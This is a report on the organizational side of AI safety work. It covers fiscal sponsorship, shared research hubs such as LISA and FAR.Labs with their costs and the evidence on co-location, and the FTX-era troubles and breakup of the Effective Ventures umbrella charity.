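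A written right to leave should include a deadline for transferring the money, such as 60 days. Philly Bridge & Jawn, a cooking program for teenagers, left FNC in January 2025 after asking for financial records and receiving versions that did not match. The program lost no money, but its funds did not arrive until May, about three months before FNC froze payments. Some of the projects still with FNC in 2026 may have had contracts that required them to stay. A right to leave helps only while the sponsor has cash, so a project has to use it at the first unexplained late payment or wrong balance.

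A team can also ask its funder to pay in installments. If a $500,000 grant arrives in four equal quarterly payments and the team spends each one before the next, the sponsor never holds more than $125,000 of it. The team then doesn't need good records or a quick exit to protect the other $375,000.

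## Shared offices and research hubs

Sharing an office carries less financial risk than relying on a fiscal sponsor, whose collapse can cause a project to lose its grants. A team in a shared office keeps its own money, so if the office closes, the team has to find other desks but risks little more than a deposit.

Supporters of shared offices say that sharing lowers day-to-day operating costs and that researchers do better work when they regularly meet people from other groups. The evidence for these two claims is very different, so they are best judged separately.

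### What members get and who can join

FAR AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs FAR.Labs, a typical hub in downtown Berkeley. Members can have private offices, dedicated desks or hot-desks, along with meals and a gym. LISA offers much the same in London, with 24-hour access, monitors, phone booths and help finding accommodation.

FAR AI's job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager* (2025) shows how much work running a shared office involves. The manager orders food and supplies, deals with cleaners and repairs, controls access to the building, shows new members around, and sets up rooms for events of up to 75 people. A small organization with its own office has to do most of these jobs itself.

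Hubs choose their members, unlike most commercial co-working companies. At LISA, two directors and an advisory board of the heads of member organizations originally decided on applications. Fox and colleagues say they judged applicants on research ability, agreement with LISA's mission and "cultural fit", and mostly admitted residents with a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. FAR.Labs requires members to work on AI safety or a related area, which can include advocacy and fundraising, and prioritizes organizations over individuals.

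LISA expected many applications from researchers visiting from abroad and from people in Britain who wanted to come in once or twice a week. It hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Long-term residents pay a rate that depends on their circumstances, and LISA has invited people who can't pay to apply anyway.

### The London Initiative for Safe AI

LISA opened in September 2023. Several of its founders came from the training program MATS, including both MATS co-directors. Early members included BlueDot Impact, Apollo Research and Leap Labs. LISA has also hosted independent researchers, remote staff of universities and companies, and training programs, including ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal and an extension of MATS. The training programs bring in new people every few months, some of whom then go to work for the member organizations.

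In a proposal to funders, LISA set out three possible yearly budgets for an office with room for 120 researchers.

| Budget | What it pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | LISA's staff and minimal office functions | $1.22 million |
| Core | The above, plus subsidized space for individuals and new organizations | $2.28 million |
| Core and fellowships | The above, plus ten research fellows | $3.74 million |

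Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months. Open Philanthropy also recommended £640,000 over two years for the co-working space and a separate $237,000 for general support. Two larger general grants followed, £563,600 in July 2024 (Good Ventures, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2024) and £1,268,000 in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). Open Philanthropy recommended all four grants, which total about $3.4 million.

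According to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA's founders formed a company in June 2023, and the Commission registered it as a charity on January 14, 2025. At about that time, LISA had five full-time staff and advertised for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000 a year. The new chief executive would be responsible for admissions and for finding more donors and other sources of income.

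LISA has agreed to take a much larger office, with 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building in King's Cross, and expects to move in 2027, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). Its chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, said that LISA had outgrown its current office and that the new one would have room for organizations that do not exist yet.

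The floor area gives a rough idea of how many people that means. *Reflector @ Tribeca*, the estate agent JLL's listing for the same building, allows about 108 square feet per desk, which would give LISA 760 desks. AI companies have planned for more space per person. Bisnow reports that Anthropic's new London office can hold about 800 people in 158,000 square feet, or 198 square feet each. At that density, LISA would have room for 415 people. A hub needs space for events and meals, so 415 is probably closer.

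Even 415 places would be more than three times the 120 in LISA's early budgets, and equal to over a third of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. They would cost $4.2 million a year at the basic budget's rate of about $10,200 per place, and LISA's largest known grant is $1.6 million. LISA will need much more income from members, much larger grants, or both, and it will have to pay most of its rent even if the desks fill slowly.

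### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley were popular but closed for reasons other than money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened them in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and related subjects. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the offices at some point. FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there.

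Lightcone spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink, and $5,000 on contractors. Its own staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year, bringing the annual total to about $1.4 million. Lightcone also gave a figure of $2.25 million for one year, but that included related leased properties called Lighthouses.

Lightcone estimated that its rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. At a normal rent, it would have saved about $280,000 a year. It had started in a WeWork, a commercial co-working building, to test whether people would use an office at all. Setting up there took three weeks and avoided a lease of one or two years. Lightcone then spent about a year deciding where to move, and kept paying extra to be able to leave at two months' notice.

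Lightcone announced in January 2023 that it would close the offices, and their last day was March 24. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had come to doubt that the people and organizations it supported were making the world safer. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had greatly strengthened these doubts. FTX's charitable fund had helped fund Lightcone that year, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Habryka also thought that some safety research was speeding up the development of dangerous AI. He could not justify spending so much effort and money on helping nearly everyone around him do more.

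Ben Pace, a colleague who helped run the offices, gave more practical reasons. Lightcone was renovating a hotel a few miles away, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in the offices to know how they were working. An office was also hard to experiment with, because once people depend on their desks, the host mostly has to avoid disrupting them. Although the offices were meant to bring people together, he saw few new projects start between people who did not already know each other well.

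However, Pace also interviewed the heads of the three resident organizations and 13 other users before the closure, and learned of benefits he had not known about. Lightcone went on to open Lighthaven, a venue in the former hotel that mainly hosts events and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents. Lighthaven charges for most things. Lightcone's staff later wrote that charging made relations with users less "weird and sycophantic", and that they now preferred to charge even if this prevented some worthwhile arrangements.

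### FAR.Labs and smaller arrangements

FAR AI opened FAR.Labs in March 2023, the same month it lost its space at the Lightcone Offices. By that autumn the hub had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations, and FAR AI wanted 40 to 50. The hub had more than 40 members in 2025.

FAR.Labs relies much less on donors than LISA or the Lightcone Offices. In 2023, FAR AI said the hub ran at cost or a slight loss and that it wanted members to support the office fully. Fees pay for running the office day to day, and grants pay for workshops, programs and outside visitors. This division is sensible because members can judge whether a desk is worth its price, but few would pay for an event that mostly benefits people from elsewhere.

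Constellation, also in Berkeley, began as an office run by Redwood Research and became an independent research center. It hosts several organizations and brings in outside researchers through programs such as the Astra Fellowship.

Mox, a co-working space and incubator in San Francisco, also lets staff of its partner organizations use the space for free twice a month. Its partners include Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it lists METR among the organizations whose people have worked or attended events there. A team can't use this arrangement for its main workplace, but it suits people who visit the city occasionally, or who have an office but want somewhere to go in the evenings.

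Trajan House in Oxford depended heavily on a few related institutions. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the sponsor that is preparing to close, shared it with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Both institutes have since closed, according to EV UK's *TRUSTEES' REPORT AND FINANCIAL STATEMENTS*. A hub with many unrelated tenants is less likely to lose most of them within a few years.

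### The subsidy for each member

The table below puts the known costs on a common basis. It uses 100 people for the Lightcone Offices and the 120 places in LISA's budgets, and converts LISA's grants to dollars at the rates its funder used.

| | Yearly amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, all costs | $1,395,000 | $14,000 |
| Lightcone Offices, rent only | $840,000 | $8,400 |
| LISA, basic budget | $1,220,000 | $10,200 |
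| LISA, core budget | $2,280,000 | $19,000 |
| LISA, two-year £640,000 grant only | $411,000 | $3,400 |
| LISA, four known grants spread over 40 months | $1,033,000 | $8,600 |
| Desk in the earlier four-person budget | | $7,200 |

The subsidy at the Lightcone Offices was close to the full $14,000 because users mostly did not pay, while the subsidy for everyday costs at FAR.Labs was near zero in 2023.

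LISA's subsidy is harder to calculate. Only one of the four grants, for £640,000, has a stated period. That grant alone comes to $3,400 per place per year, about half the price of an ordinary desk. If all four grants had to last from the opening until December 2026, the subsidy would be $8,600 per place per year, more than the price of an ordinary desk. Money from other donors would raise this figure. If only 80 of the 120 places were in use, the subsidy per member would be 50% higher.

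On these figures, desks in a hub are no cheaper than desks on the market. The $7,200 market price is an assumption, but Lightcone paid more than that per desk in rent alone. Even at a normal rent, a desk there would have cost $5,600 before food or staff. LISA's basic budget is $3,000 more per person than the assumed market price.

The savings have to come from members' time. For a team of four, the extra cost of LISA's basic budget is $12,000 a year. At the $80 an hour used earlier for a founder's time, the hub would have to save the team 150 hours a year, or about three hours a week, to break even. That is plausible if the team would otherwise run its own office, where someone has to find the premises, buy furniture, fix the internet and order lunch, but less plausible if it would otherwise use a commercial co-working space, which already handles most of this. Under LISA's core budget, the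 team would have to save about 590 hours a year, far more than office work could take up, so LISA would need to provide some other benefit to justify the cost.

Hubs also don't seem to become much cheaper to staff per member as they grow. LISA had five full-time staff for up to 120 people, or one for every 24. FAR.Labs had at least two, a space manager and a community manager, for just over 40. The largest saving on staff comes at the start, when a team of four that could never afford its own office manager gets a share of one. Assuming pay at the middle of the advertised range plus 20% for taxes and benefits, the manager at FAR.Labs costs about $3,200 per member, compared with about $32,000 per person in an office of four.

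### Research on working close together

Most evidence that contact between researchers improves their work is weak, because people who want to work together choose to sit together. A few studies avoid this problem by using moves or seating plans that the people being studied did not choose.

Christian Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) studied the Jussieu science campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move over many years. Their new locations depended largely on which space was free. Laboratories that ended up in the same place became 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. The increase came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. When later moves separated neighboring laboratories, they did not collaborate any less.

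Even if sharing a hub multiplies the number of joint projects by 3.5, the increase can be small. Suppose a hub houses ten organizations, which makes 45 possible pairs, and each pair would have a 1% chance of starting a joint project in a given year if they worked apart. The organizations would then start 0.45 projects a year apart and about 1.6 in the hub. If the extra 1.1 projects were the only benefit, LISA's £640,000 grant would work out to about $365,000 per extra project. With a 5% starting chance, that falls to $73,000. The true starting chance is unknown, and individual residents form many more pairs than organizations do.

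In *Proximate (Co-)Working* (2024), Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Catalini studied a setting closer to an AI safety hub. They followed 251 start-ups in a large American technology co-working building that assigned rooms in a way unrelated to the companies' preferences. Proximity made a start-up more likely to adopt a web technology that another already used, but only at very short range. Start-ups more than 20 meters apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors. Technologies spread most between companies that were unlike each other but socialized.

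LISA's new building has 82,000 square feet across six floors, an average of about 1,270 square meters each, so a square floor would measure about 36 meters on a side. Many members on the same floor would be too far apart for this effect, as would nearly all members on different floors. LISA would have to rely on shared meals and events to bring them together.

A single meeting may be enough to start some collaborations. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they told each other about their work. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who attended different ones. The effect is smaller than in Paris, and the outcomes differ, but an evening event costs far less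 than a year of rent. The result also suggests that being in the same institution is not enough for researchers to find each other.

None of these studies involved AI safety groups, and adopting a neighbor's software or applying for a grant is very different from doing better research. Catalini found that laboratories that moved near each other pursued more projects of both high and low quality. Still, the studies show that location can cause collaboration, which testimonials cannot establish.

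LISA published statements from five organizations and programs, with examples of how contact between people at the center had been useful. Apollo's head credited the center with several research collaborations. Leap Labs met its first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, there. One MATS participant took a job with a member organization. BlueDot found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the British government. Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot also said that the center relieved them of logistical work, though none said how many hours it saved.

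These accounts are specific and believable, and the two about hiring are easy to check. But LISA collected them to raise money, and four of the five people who wrote them sat on its advisory board. They also describe only what happened in the office, not what would have happened without it. Leap Labs might have found an equally good researcher through an advertisement.

LISA's list of research papers is weaker evidence. LISA lists five whose authors mainly worked from its offices, including *The Reversal Curse* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. All five appeared in September or October 2023, within weeks of the opening, so the authors must have done most of the research before then.

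The claim that hubs help people meet and recruit each other is therefore fairly well supported. It is plausible that hubs also produce better safety research, but none has tested this. A hub with more suitable applicants than desks could test it cheaply by choosing among them by lottery, then comparing the work and collaborations of those admitted and those turned away two years later. It could also assign desks at random at no cost.

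### Shared blind spots, selection and distraction

The contact that makes hubs useful may also make their members think alike. In Paris, laboratories that moved together grew more similar in the topics they studied and the literature they cited, while those that moved apart grew less similar. This weakens the case for funding many small groups with different ideas, because if groups that share an office converge on the same few ideas, funders are paying for separate organizations but getting less variety than they expected.

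Fox and colleagues recognized the risk and said that LISA would support a wide range of research agendas, guard against groupthink and expect some ideas to fail. These are reasonable aims, but the admissions process worked against them somewhat, because the heads of existing member organizations helped choose new ones and people tend to rate work like their own more highly. The hubs are also connected through LISA's trustees, who include Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI.

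Habryka reported that many people in Berkeley found it hard to think clearly in the social environment there, and that some said they had better ideas after moving away. He did not know whether their work had improved. The study of start-ups suggests that a hub should mix different kinds of members and make sure they socialize. LISA's short-term visitors help with this, as do the large events at Lighthaven for people from neighboring fields.

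When a hub chooses its members carefully and becomes the place where people hear about jobs and grants, researchers left out are at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability. Pace wrote that in the last year of the Lightcone Offices he had admitted people largely for their standing in effective altruism, such as having a major funder, and that he no longer trusted this as a sign of good work. Habryka had given in to pressure to exclude interesting people who were socially awkward, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

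Admitting everyone to a hub would cause other problems, because members discuss unpublished and sometimes sensitive results. Fox and colleagues give security as one reason why ordinary offices do not suit AI safety groups. A hub can remain selective about who gets a desk while opening more of its events. In London, people who would not get into LISA also have Arcadia, which runs events for students and young professionals who are new to AI safety. Most people who use Arcadia's office come as individuals.

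Of the objections to shared offices, distraction has the best evidence. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, 2023) compared software engineers at a large American company whose teams were either in one building or split between two, several blocks apart. Engineers who sat near all their teammates received about a fifth more comments on their code, and the difference largely disappeared when the pandemic closed the offices. But sitting together also reduced the amount of code that engineers wrote, especially senior engineers, who spent time helping the others. Experienced researchers in a hub probably also get less of their own work done because of conversations that mainly benefit newcomers. That may be good for the field, but it gives senior researchers a reason to stay away.

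Office layout matters too. *The Impact of the 'Open' Workspace on Human Collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) used wearable sensors to track employees at two large companies before and after a move to open-plan offices. Time spent talking face to face fell by about 70%, and people sent more electronic messages. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the companies may have contributed. The result still suggests that people avoid conversation when they can't get away from each other, which supports the mix of private rooms and common areas at LISA and FAR.Labs.

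### The pull of expensive cities

LISA, FAR.Labs, Constellation and Mox are all in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, two of the most expensive places in the world to employ someone. A hub makes its city more attractive to other organizations, which then have to pay higher rent, and salaries that cover the local cost of living. For a small team, the extra salary costs more than the desks. If an expensive city adds 15% to the $576,000 yearly payroll of the four-person nonprofit described earlier, the extra $86,400 is three times what the team would spend on ordinary desks.

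Fox and colleagues had good reasons to choose London. They described it as the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and it is close to British policymakers and several strong universities. Many researchers there did not want to move to California or could not get a US visa. A hub in London gives them less reason to move to the Bay Area, which is even more expensive.

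Being near AI companies means that LISA, a charity, competes with much richer organizations for office space and staff. OpenAI is taking 89,000 square feet near LISA's new building, and Anthropic's 158,000 square feet are also nearby. La Vie Zine reports that demand from AI businesses is making good office space in the area harder to find. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also hired LISA residents. LISA regards this as part of its mission when the jobs are in safety research, but a small member organization that loses its best researcher may disagree.

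Researchers can get some of the benefit without moving. The laboratories in Paris kept collaborating after they separated, which suggests that people need to be in the same place mainly to find each other and start a project. A researcher who lives somewhere cheaper could spend one month a year at LISA and work from home the rest of the year. The month would cost about $850 at the basic budget's rate, plus travel and accommodation.

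## Effective Ventures: one legal entity for many projects

Teams in an umbrella institution usually share a board, bank accounts and legal liabilities, unlike organizations that only share an office. The best documented example is Effective Ventures, which began in 2011. By 2022 it hosted many of the main organizations in effective altruism, and in 2023 it decided to close. Its former projects include BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy.

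Effective Ventures is two charities, one British and one American, each with its own board. Together they let a project hire staff and receive tax-deductible donations in both countries. The arrangement followed Model A, so every project was legally part of the charities.

### From two projects to eleven

Effective Ventures began as a legal home for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). One of its projects, which runs conferences and an online forum, later used the same name. The parent charities then renamed themselves Effective Ventures, and CEA now refers only to the project.

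By November 2022 the charities had eleven named projects: GovAI, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, CEA, EA Funds, Longview Philanthropy, the Forethought Foundation (a research group), Non-Trivial (a program for teenagers), Asterisk (a magazine) and Wytham Abbey (a conference venue). Three people also did independent research under the same charities.

Each project had its own name, leader and strategy, while a central team ran the back office. EV Operations' *Who we are* lists accounting, budgeting, hiring, payroll, visas, legal compliance, grantmaking, fundraising, cybersecurity and office management among the team's services. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Operations team at CEA transforms*, the team grew from 7 to 20 full-time staff in about six months of 2022. By then it supported more than 120 staff in 11 organizations and was processing over 30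 visas at once. It expected to manage $80 million that year, twice as much as the year before.

Effective Ventures had about one operations specialist for every six staff, compared with one for every ten in Rethink Priorities' sponsorship program. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Effective Ventures team also processed grants to outside groups and managed property.

The team expected economies of scale to increase as it took on more projects. Later accounts don't show unusually low overhead. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* puts support costs at 40% of direct costs, excluding grants, up from 36% the previous year. The median in the study of 20 well-known nonprofits was also 40%. However, these were years of crisis and closure. Professional fees came to £1.7 million in the earlier year, and without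 them support costs would have been 26% of direct costs. The accounts therefore don't show how cheap the shared back office was in normal times.

### Seven board members and one lawyer

The management of Effective Ventures did not keep up with its growth. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, later wrote that in mid-2022 Effective Ventures had only one in-house lawyer, who had started in July and covered every project that operated in Britain. The American charity had none.

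Neither charity had a chief executive before the crisis. *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rebecca Kagan, 2023) explained that project leaders had reported directly to the two boards, which had seven members between them. These volunteers spent more time on their duties than most nonprofit board members do, but they oversaw so many projects that each one got less attention than a typical nonprofit gets from its board.

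The British charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the year after, according to OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Both figures probably include the American charity, which the British one controlled until December 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the British charity had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew. The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022 and did not ask new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022.

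The charities also had no clear rule for what would happen if a project ran out of money or endangered the others. In 2022, some projects spent grants that the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they spent the charities' unrestricted money, which nobody had allotted to them. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia lost its projects' money by similarly covering overdrafts routinely.

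### How FTX's collapse reached every project

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Effective Ventures had received millions of dollars from FTX and its foundation that year and was counting on millions more. One of its trustees was chief executive of the foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's main fund. Effective Ventures' projects shared a legal entity, so even those that had never dealt with FTX were affected.

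The most direct threat was that the people managing what remained of FTX after its bankruptcy (the estate) could try to recover payments it had made earlier, including gifts. The estate's claim was against Effective Ventures' two charities, which also held every other project's funds. At first Effective Ventures did not know how much FTX money it had. It had to establish which payments came from companies related to FTX, which charity held the money, and how much the projects had already spent.

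In December 2023 the charities announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million, so the American one paid about $22.5 million. All of the money came from FTX's own donations or from other funds whose donors supported this use. No project lost donations meant for its own work, but the projects could not be sure of this for 13 months.

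The regulator's inquiry also covered the whole charity. The British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when it reported FTX's collapse to the Charity Commission on November 19, 2022. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. In February 2023 the trustees also reported a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, and the Commission looked into that too. The inquiry lasted 17 months.

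The Charity Commission concluded in May 2024 that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly. They had set the FTX money aside, excluded the two trustees with ties to FTX from decisions about it, and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before dealing with it. The Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX funds had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It found weaknesses in governance and financial control, but said the trustees had tried to correct them as soon as they could. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud at FTX. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000.

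Meanwhile, staff of every project needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX. Lawyers had warned that the estate might use a careless remark against the charities, in which case all the projects would have shared the cost. Effective Ventures relaxed the rule slightly in late December 2022. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss its relationship with FTX or its legal structure, but some were still confused or afraid and said less than they could have. Robinson believes the policy seriously damaged trust and made it harder for people to understand what had happened. He is still unsure whether adopting it was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits.

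The restrictions went beyond public statements. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, said the board had ordered the organization to stop its pledge drive. He said the board had made a cautious general rule and had no time to consider exceptions. 80,000 Hours also had to appoint an interim chief executive when Howie Lempel took leave from the role to run the British charity.

### Elizabeth's argument and the replies

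In 2023 a blogger who writes as Elizabeth argued that sharing a legal entity discourages risk-taking and openness. Elizabeth had run a sponsored project and thought sponsorship worked well for small or temporary projects. But the law treats every project in an entity as part of one organization, and the public is suspicious when such projects claim to be independent, so one project's mistake can damage all the others. The easiest protection is for every project to take fewer risks, including some that would have been worth taking if the project were independent.

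A project also has to spend time asking the others about its plans, which takes their attention from more important work even if nobody objects. Sometimes nobody finds a version of a plan that everyone would accept, because the negotiation would take too long.

Elizabeth's main example illustrates the problem, though it is weak evidence that Effective Ventures made a bad decision. A project leader wanted to comment informally on a controversial issue, and someone at Effective Ventures refused permission. When Elizabeth checked the story, the leader added that the comments had been angry, that a revised draft might have been better, and that Effective Ventures might have agreed if the leader had persisted. Elizabeth offered to publish the leader's own account. The leader wanted to consult colleagues first, which would have taken more of everyone's time, and Elizabeth dropped the idea.

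Elizabeth also thought sponsorship makes people too used to payments from unfamiliar names. One of Elizabeth's grants from FTX's fund arrived through CEA, and the next came from a company called North Dimensions. Elizabeth assumed this was ordinary untidiness, but later learned FTX had bought the company to use its bank account.

Ozzie Gooen, whose institute, QURI, had chosen Rethink Priorities as its sponsor, argued in the comments that a sponsor which takes real responsibility for finances and operations sets a minimum standard in an area where organizations often fail. Elizabeth replied that large companies may benefit from their size, but their department heads rarely want to risk the organization for the public good. Gooen answered that plenty of departments would like to take risks that are bad for the company, and that most still gain more from its name and support than they lose in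 freedom. He had the impression that the people behind Effective Ventures had set it up too hastily for something so complex.

Gooen is probably right that a good sponsor improves a small team's administration. But better administration doesn't stop a claim against one project from putting another project's money at risk, so his reply doesn't answer Elizabeth's main point.

Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee, had offered a different defense in the comments on his post with Kagan. He argued that a small charity with little money is hardly worth suing, so it can take risks that would mostly harm other people. Inside a larger entity, it has to take those harms seriously. He recognized that this caution could go too far, because activities that could do a lot of good may also risk a lot of harm, and people may be especially reluctant to harm their colleagues' projects. He guessed that the effect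 on risk-taking was not among the most important considerations.

### The arithmetic of shared risk

Suppose each of 11 projects has a 1% chance every year of causing an event, such as a major lawsuit, that harms everyone in the same legal entity. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the projects causes one is 0.99^11, or about 89.5%. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99^11 ≈ 10.5%

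| Projects in the entity | Chance of a harmful event in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 63.4% |

Eleven projects would have such an event about every nine years between them whether they shared an entity or were separate charities, but in a shared entity it harms all 11 instead of only the one that caused it. To bring the whole entity's yearly risk down to 1%, each project would have to cut its own risk from 1% to about 0.09%.

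This can make a cautious refusal reasonable. For example, a project might want to publish a critical report that is worth $50,000 to its mission but carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost every organization in the entity $1 million in money and lost time. If the project were its own legal entity, the expected cost would be $10,000 and it should publish. If it shares the entity with ten others, the expected cost is $110,000 and the board should say no, even though it agrees that the report is useful.

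The 10.5% figure is probably too high for most umbrella institutions, because many problems stay within one project. If only one problem in five spread to the other projects, a project's yearly risk would be about 3%. Legal separation also doesn't protect organizations from a danger they already share. Independent charities that had taken FTX money would each have faced a claim from the estate, and each would have needed its own lawyers. The $750,000 bill for the Mintz investigation and related work comes to about $68,000 for each of 11 projects, which is less than many small charities would have to pay to handle a similar crisis alone.

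### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey put the shared entity's money and reputation at risk, independently of FTX. The British charity bought the fifteenth-century manor house in April 2022 to hold conferences and give researchers a place to work together. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* reports that a £17 million grant unrelated to FTX paid for it.

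The purchase became controversial just after FTX collapsed. A December 2022 question listed in EA Forum's *Effective Ventures* drew 341 comments. In its title, the poster asked why CEA had bought the house, but the buyer was the parent charity, not the project called CEA that ran conferences. Elizabeth's list of risks that a project in a shared entity should avoid includes buying a retreat center that people could describe as lavish.

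Effective Ventures closed the abbey as a venue in the year to June 2024 and tried to sell it for the original purchase price, but property experts advised a much lower one. The charity wrote off £8.6 million and sold the abbey for £6 million in November 2025, 59% below its earlier value in the accounts. The loss fell on a fund set aside for the abbey, so it didn't reduce the money that donors had given to other projects. But the charity used more than £250,000 from its central funds, which come partly from charges to the projects, for the abbey's running costs in the year to June 2025.

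### Reforms and the decision to close

Effective Ventures spent most of 2023 making changes that it could have made before the crisis. It appointed chief executives, a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff. It required each project to keep a minimum reserve and board members to disclose conflicts of interest whenever they voted. The charities also checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. By 2024, every member of both boards had been replaced.

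Robinson thought the donor checks were worthwhile but probably would not have exposed the fraud at FTX, because that would have required at least an expert financial audit. He wrote that making the reforms late raised their cost, since outside lawyers charge extra for urgent work. He also concluded that organizations in effective altruism undervalue professional experience, especially in law and finance. That conclusion is uncertain, because a commenter who had listed the major problems they knew of at Effective Ventures found that outside experts had done worse than insiders about as often as they had done better.

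In November 2023 the trustees decided to move every project into an independent entity and accept no new ones. Robinson gave several reasons:

- Most of the projects wanted to leave.
- Separate entities would stop one project's legal, financial or reputational problems from spreading to the rest.
- The projects wanted different things. Some relied on publicity and an open association with effective altruism, and others had no use for either. Effective Ventures had never told them how much risk it would accept, so the new rules after FTX seemed unpredictable.
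- An entity with a lot of money and many activities is an attractive target for lawsuits.
- Each project would get more attention from a board of its own.
- Two charities with two boards and two chief executives were expensive to coordinate.

He expected the projects to do nearly as much good on their own, though he acknowledged that the smaller ones would find it hard to run their own operations. He thought GovAI and Longview Philanthropy had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity. Most of these reasons apply to large organizations with little in common, and are weaker for a team of three, which would struggle to fill a board or an operations post.

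### Three years of departures

Effective Ventures expected the process to take one to two years. The table lists the departures with exact dates. Giving What We Can's date comes from its own announcement, and the others come from the British charity's accounts.

| Project | Date of independence | Months after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | August 31, 2024 | 9 |
| GovAI | November 15, 2024 | 12 |
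| Forethought | February 28, 2025 | 15 |
| 80,000 Hours | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| Non-Trivial | April 11, 2025 | 17 |

Longview Philanthropy, BlueDot Impact and Asterisk also left, and EA Funds merged with CEA in July 2025. That made CEA the last project.

In January 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) estimated that leaving Effective Ventures would take 12 to 24 months, because it had to create legal entities, hire staff, and deal with visas and intellectual property. Two years later it had still not left, and CEA (2026) gave a new target of early to mid-2026. When a reader asked why the last project needed to leave, CEA replied that the existing structure required two chief executives and the new one would need only one.

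Neither CEA nor Effective Ventures appears to have announced since then that the move is complete, and the British charity was still on the register in May 2026. It may outlast its final project. In a comment on his *EV updates* (2023), Robinson wrote that the legal future of Effective Ventures was unclear. If it survived, he expected it to be minimal and not to sponsor several projects again.

### What independence required

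When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures, it explained that it needed two new legal entities in Britain. 80,000 Hours Limited is a nonprofit company that runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. The 80,000 Hours Foundation is a registered charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The organization had to find seven people to serve as the company's five directors and the charity's three trustees, with one person on both boards. Although the new organization is legally separate, three of the seven worked for Effective Ventures or for one of its current or former projects.

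Moving the assets is a large task. The sponsor has to transfer each project's money to the new entity. The British charity granted £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's new British entity in the year the project left. Effective Ventures also transferred two of its leases in 2025, and its future lease commitments fell from £3.5 million to £55,000 in a year. Staff need contracts with a new employer, and some need new visa sponsorship.

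Independence also required more operations staff. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, and CEA had 66 staff in total at the end of that year. 80,000 Hours has 15 operations staff and plans to have more than 20 in 2026, according to one of its advertisements. Together the two teams have 31 people, whereas a team of 20 served all eleven organizations in mid-2022. The difference overstates what sharing had saved, because some of the increase reflects growth and the earlier team was overstretched. It still suggests that the projects now spend considerably more on administration.

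Separating even a small project can take months, without any leases or large funds to transfer. Sentient Futures began as a program called AI for Animals inside Hive, a small animal advocacy charity, and became independent about a year and a half later. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* reports that the process took about nine months from the decision to full independence. The hardest part was making the decision and telling the people involved. The account recommends separating the new organization's public identity and website first, then its money and internal systems, and finally its legal status.

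Hive first hosted the program under Model A, then switched to an arrangement similar to Model C while Sentient Futures worked toward its own charitable status. This let the new team practice running its own finances before it was fully independent.

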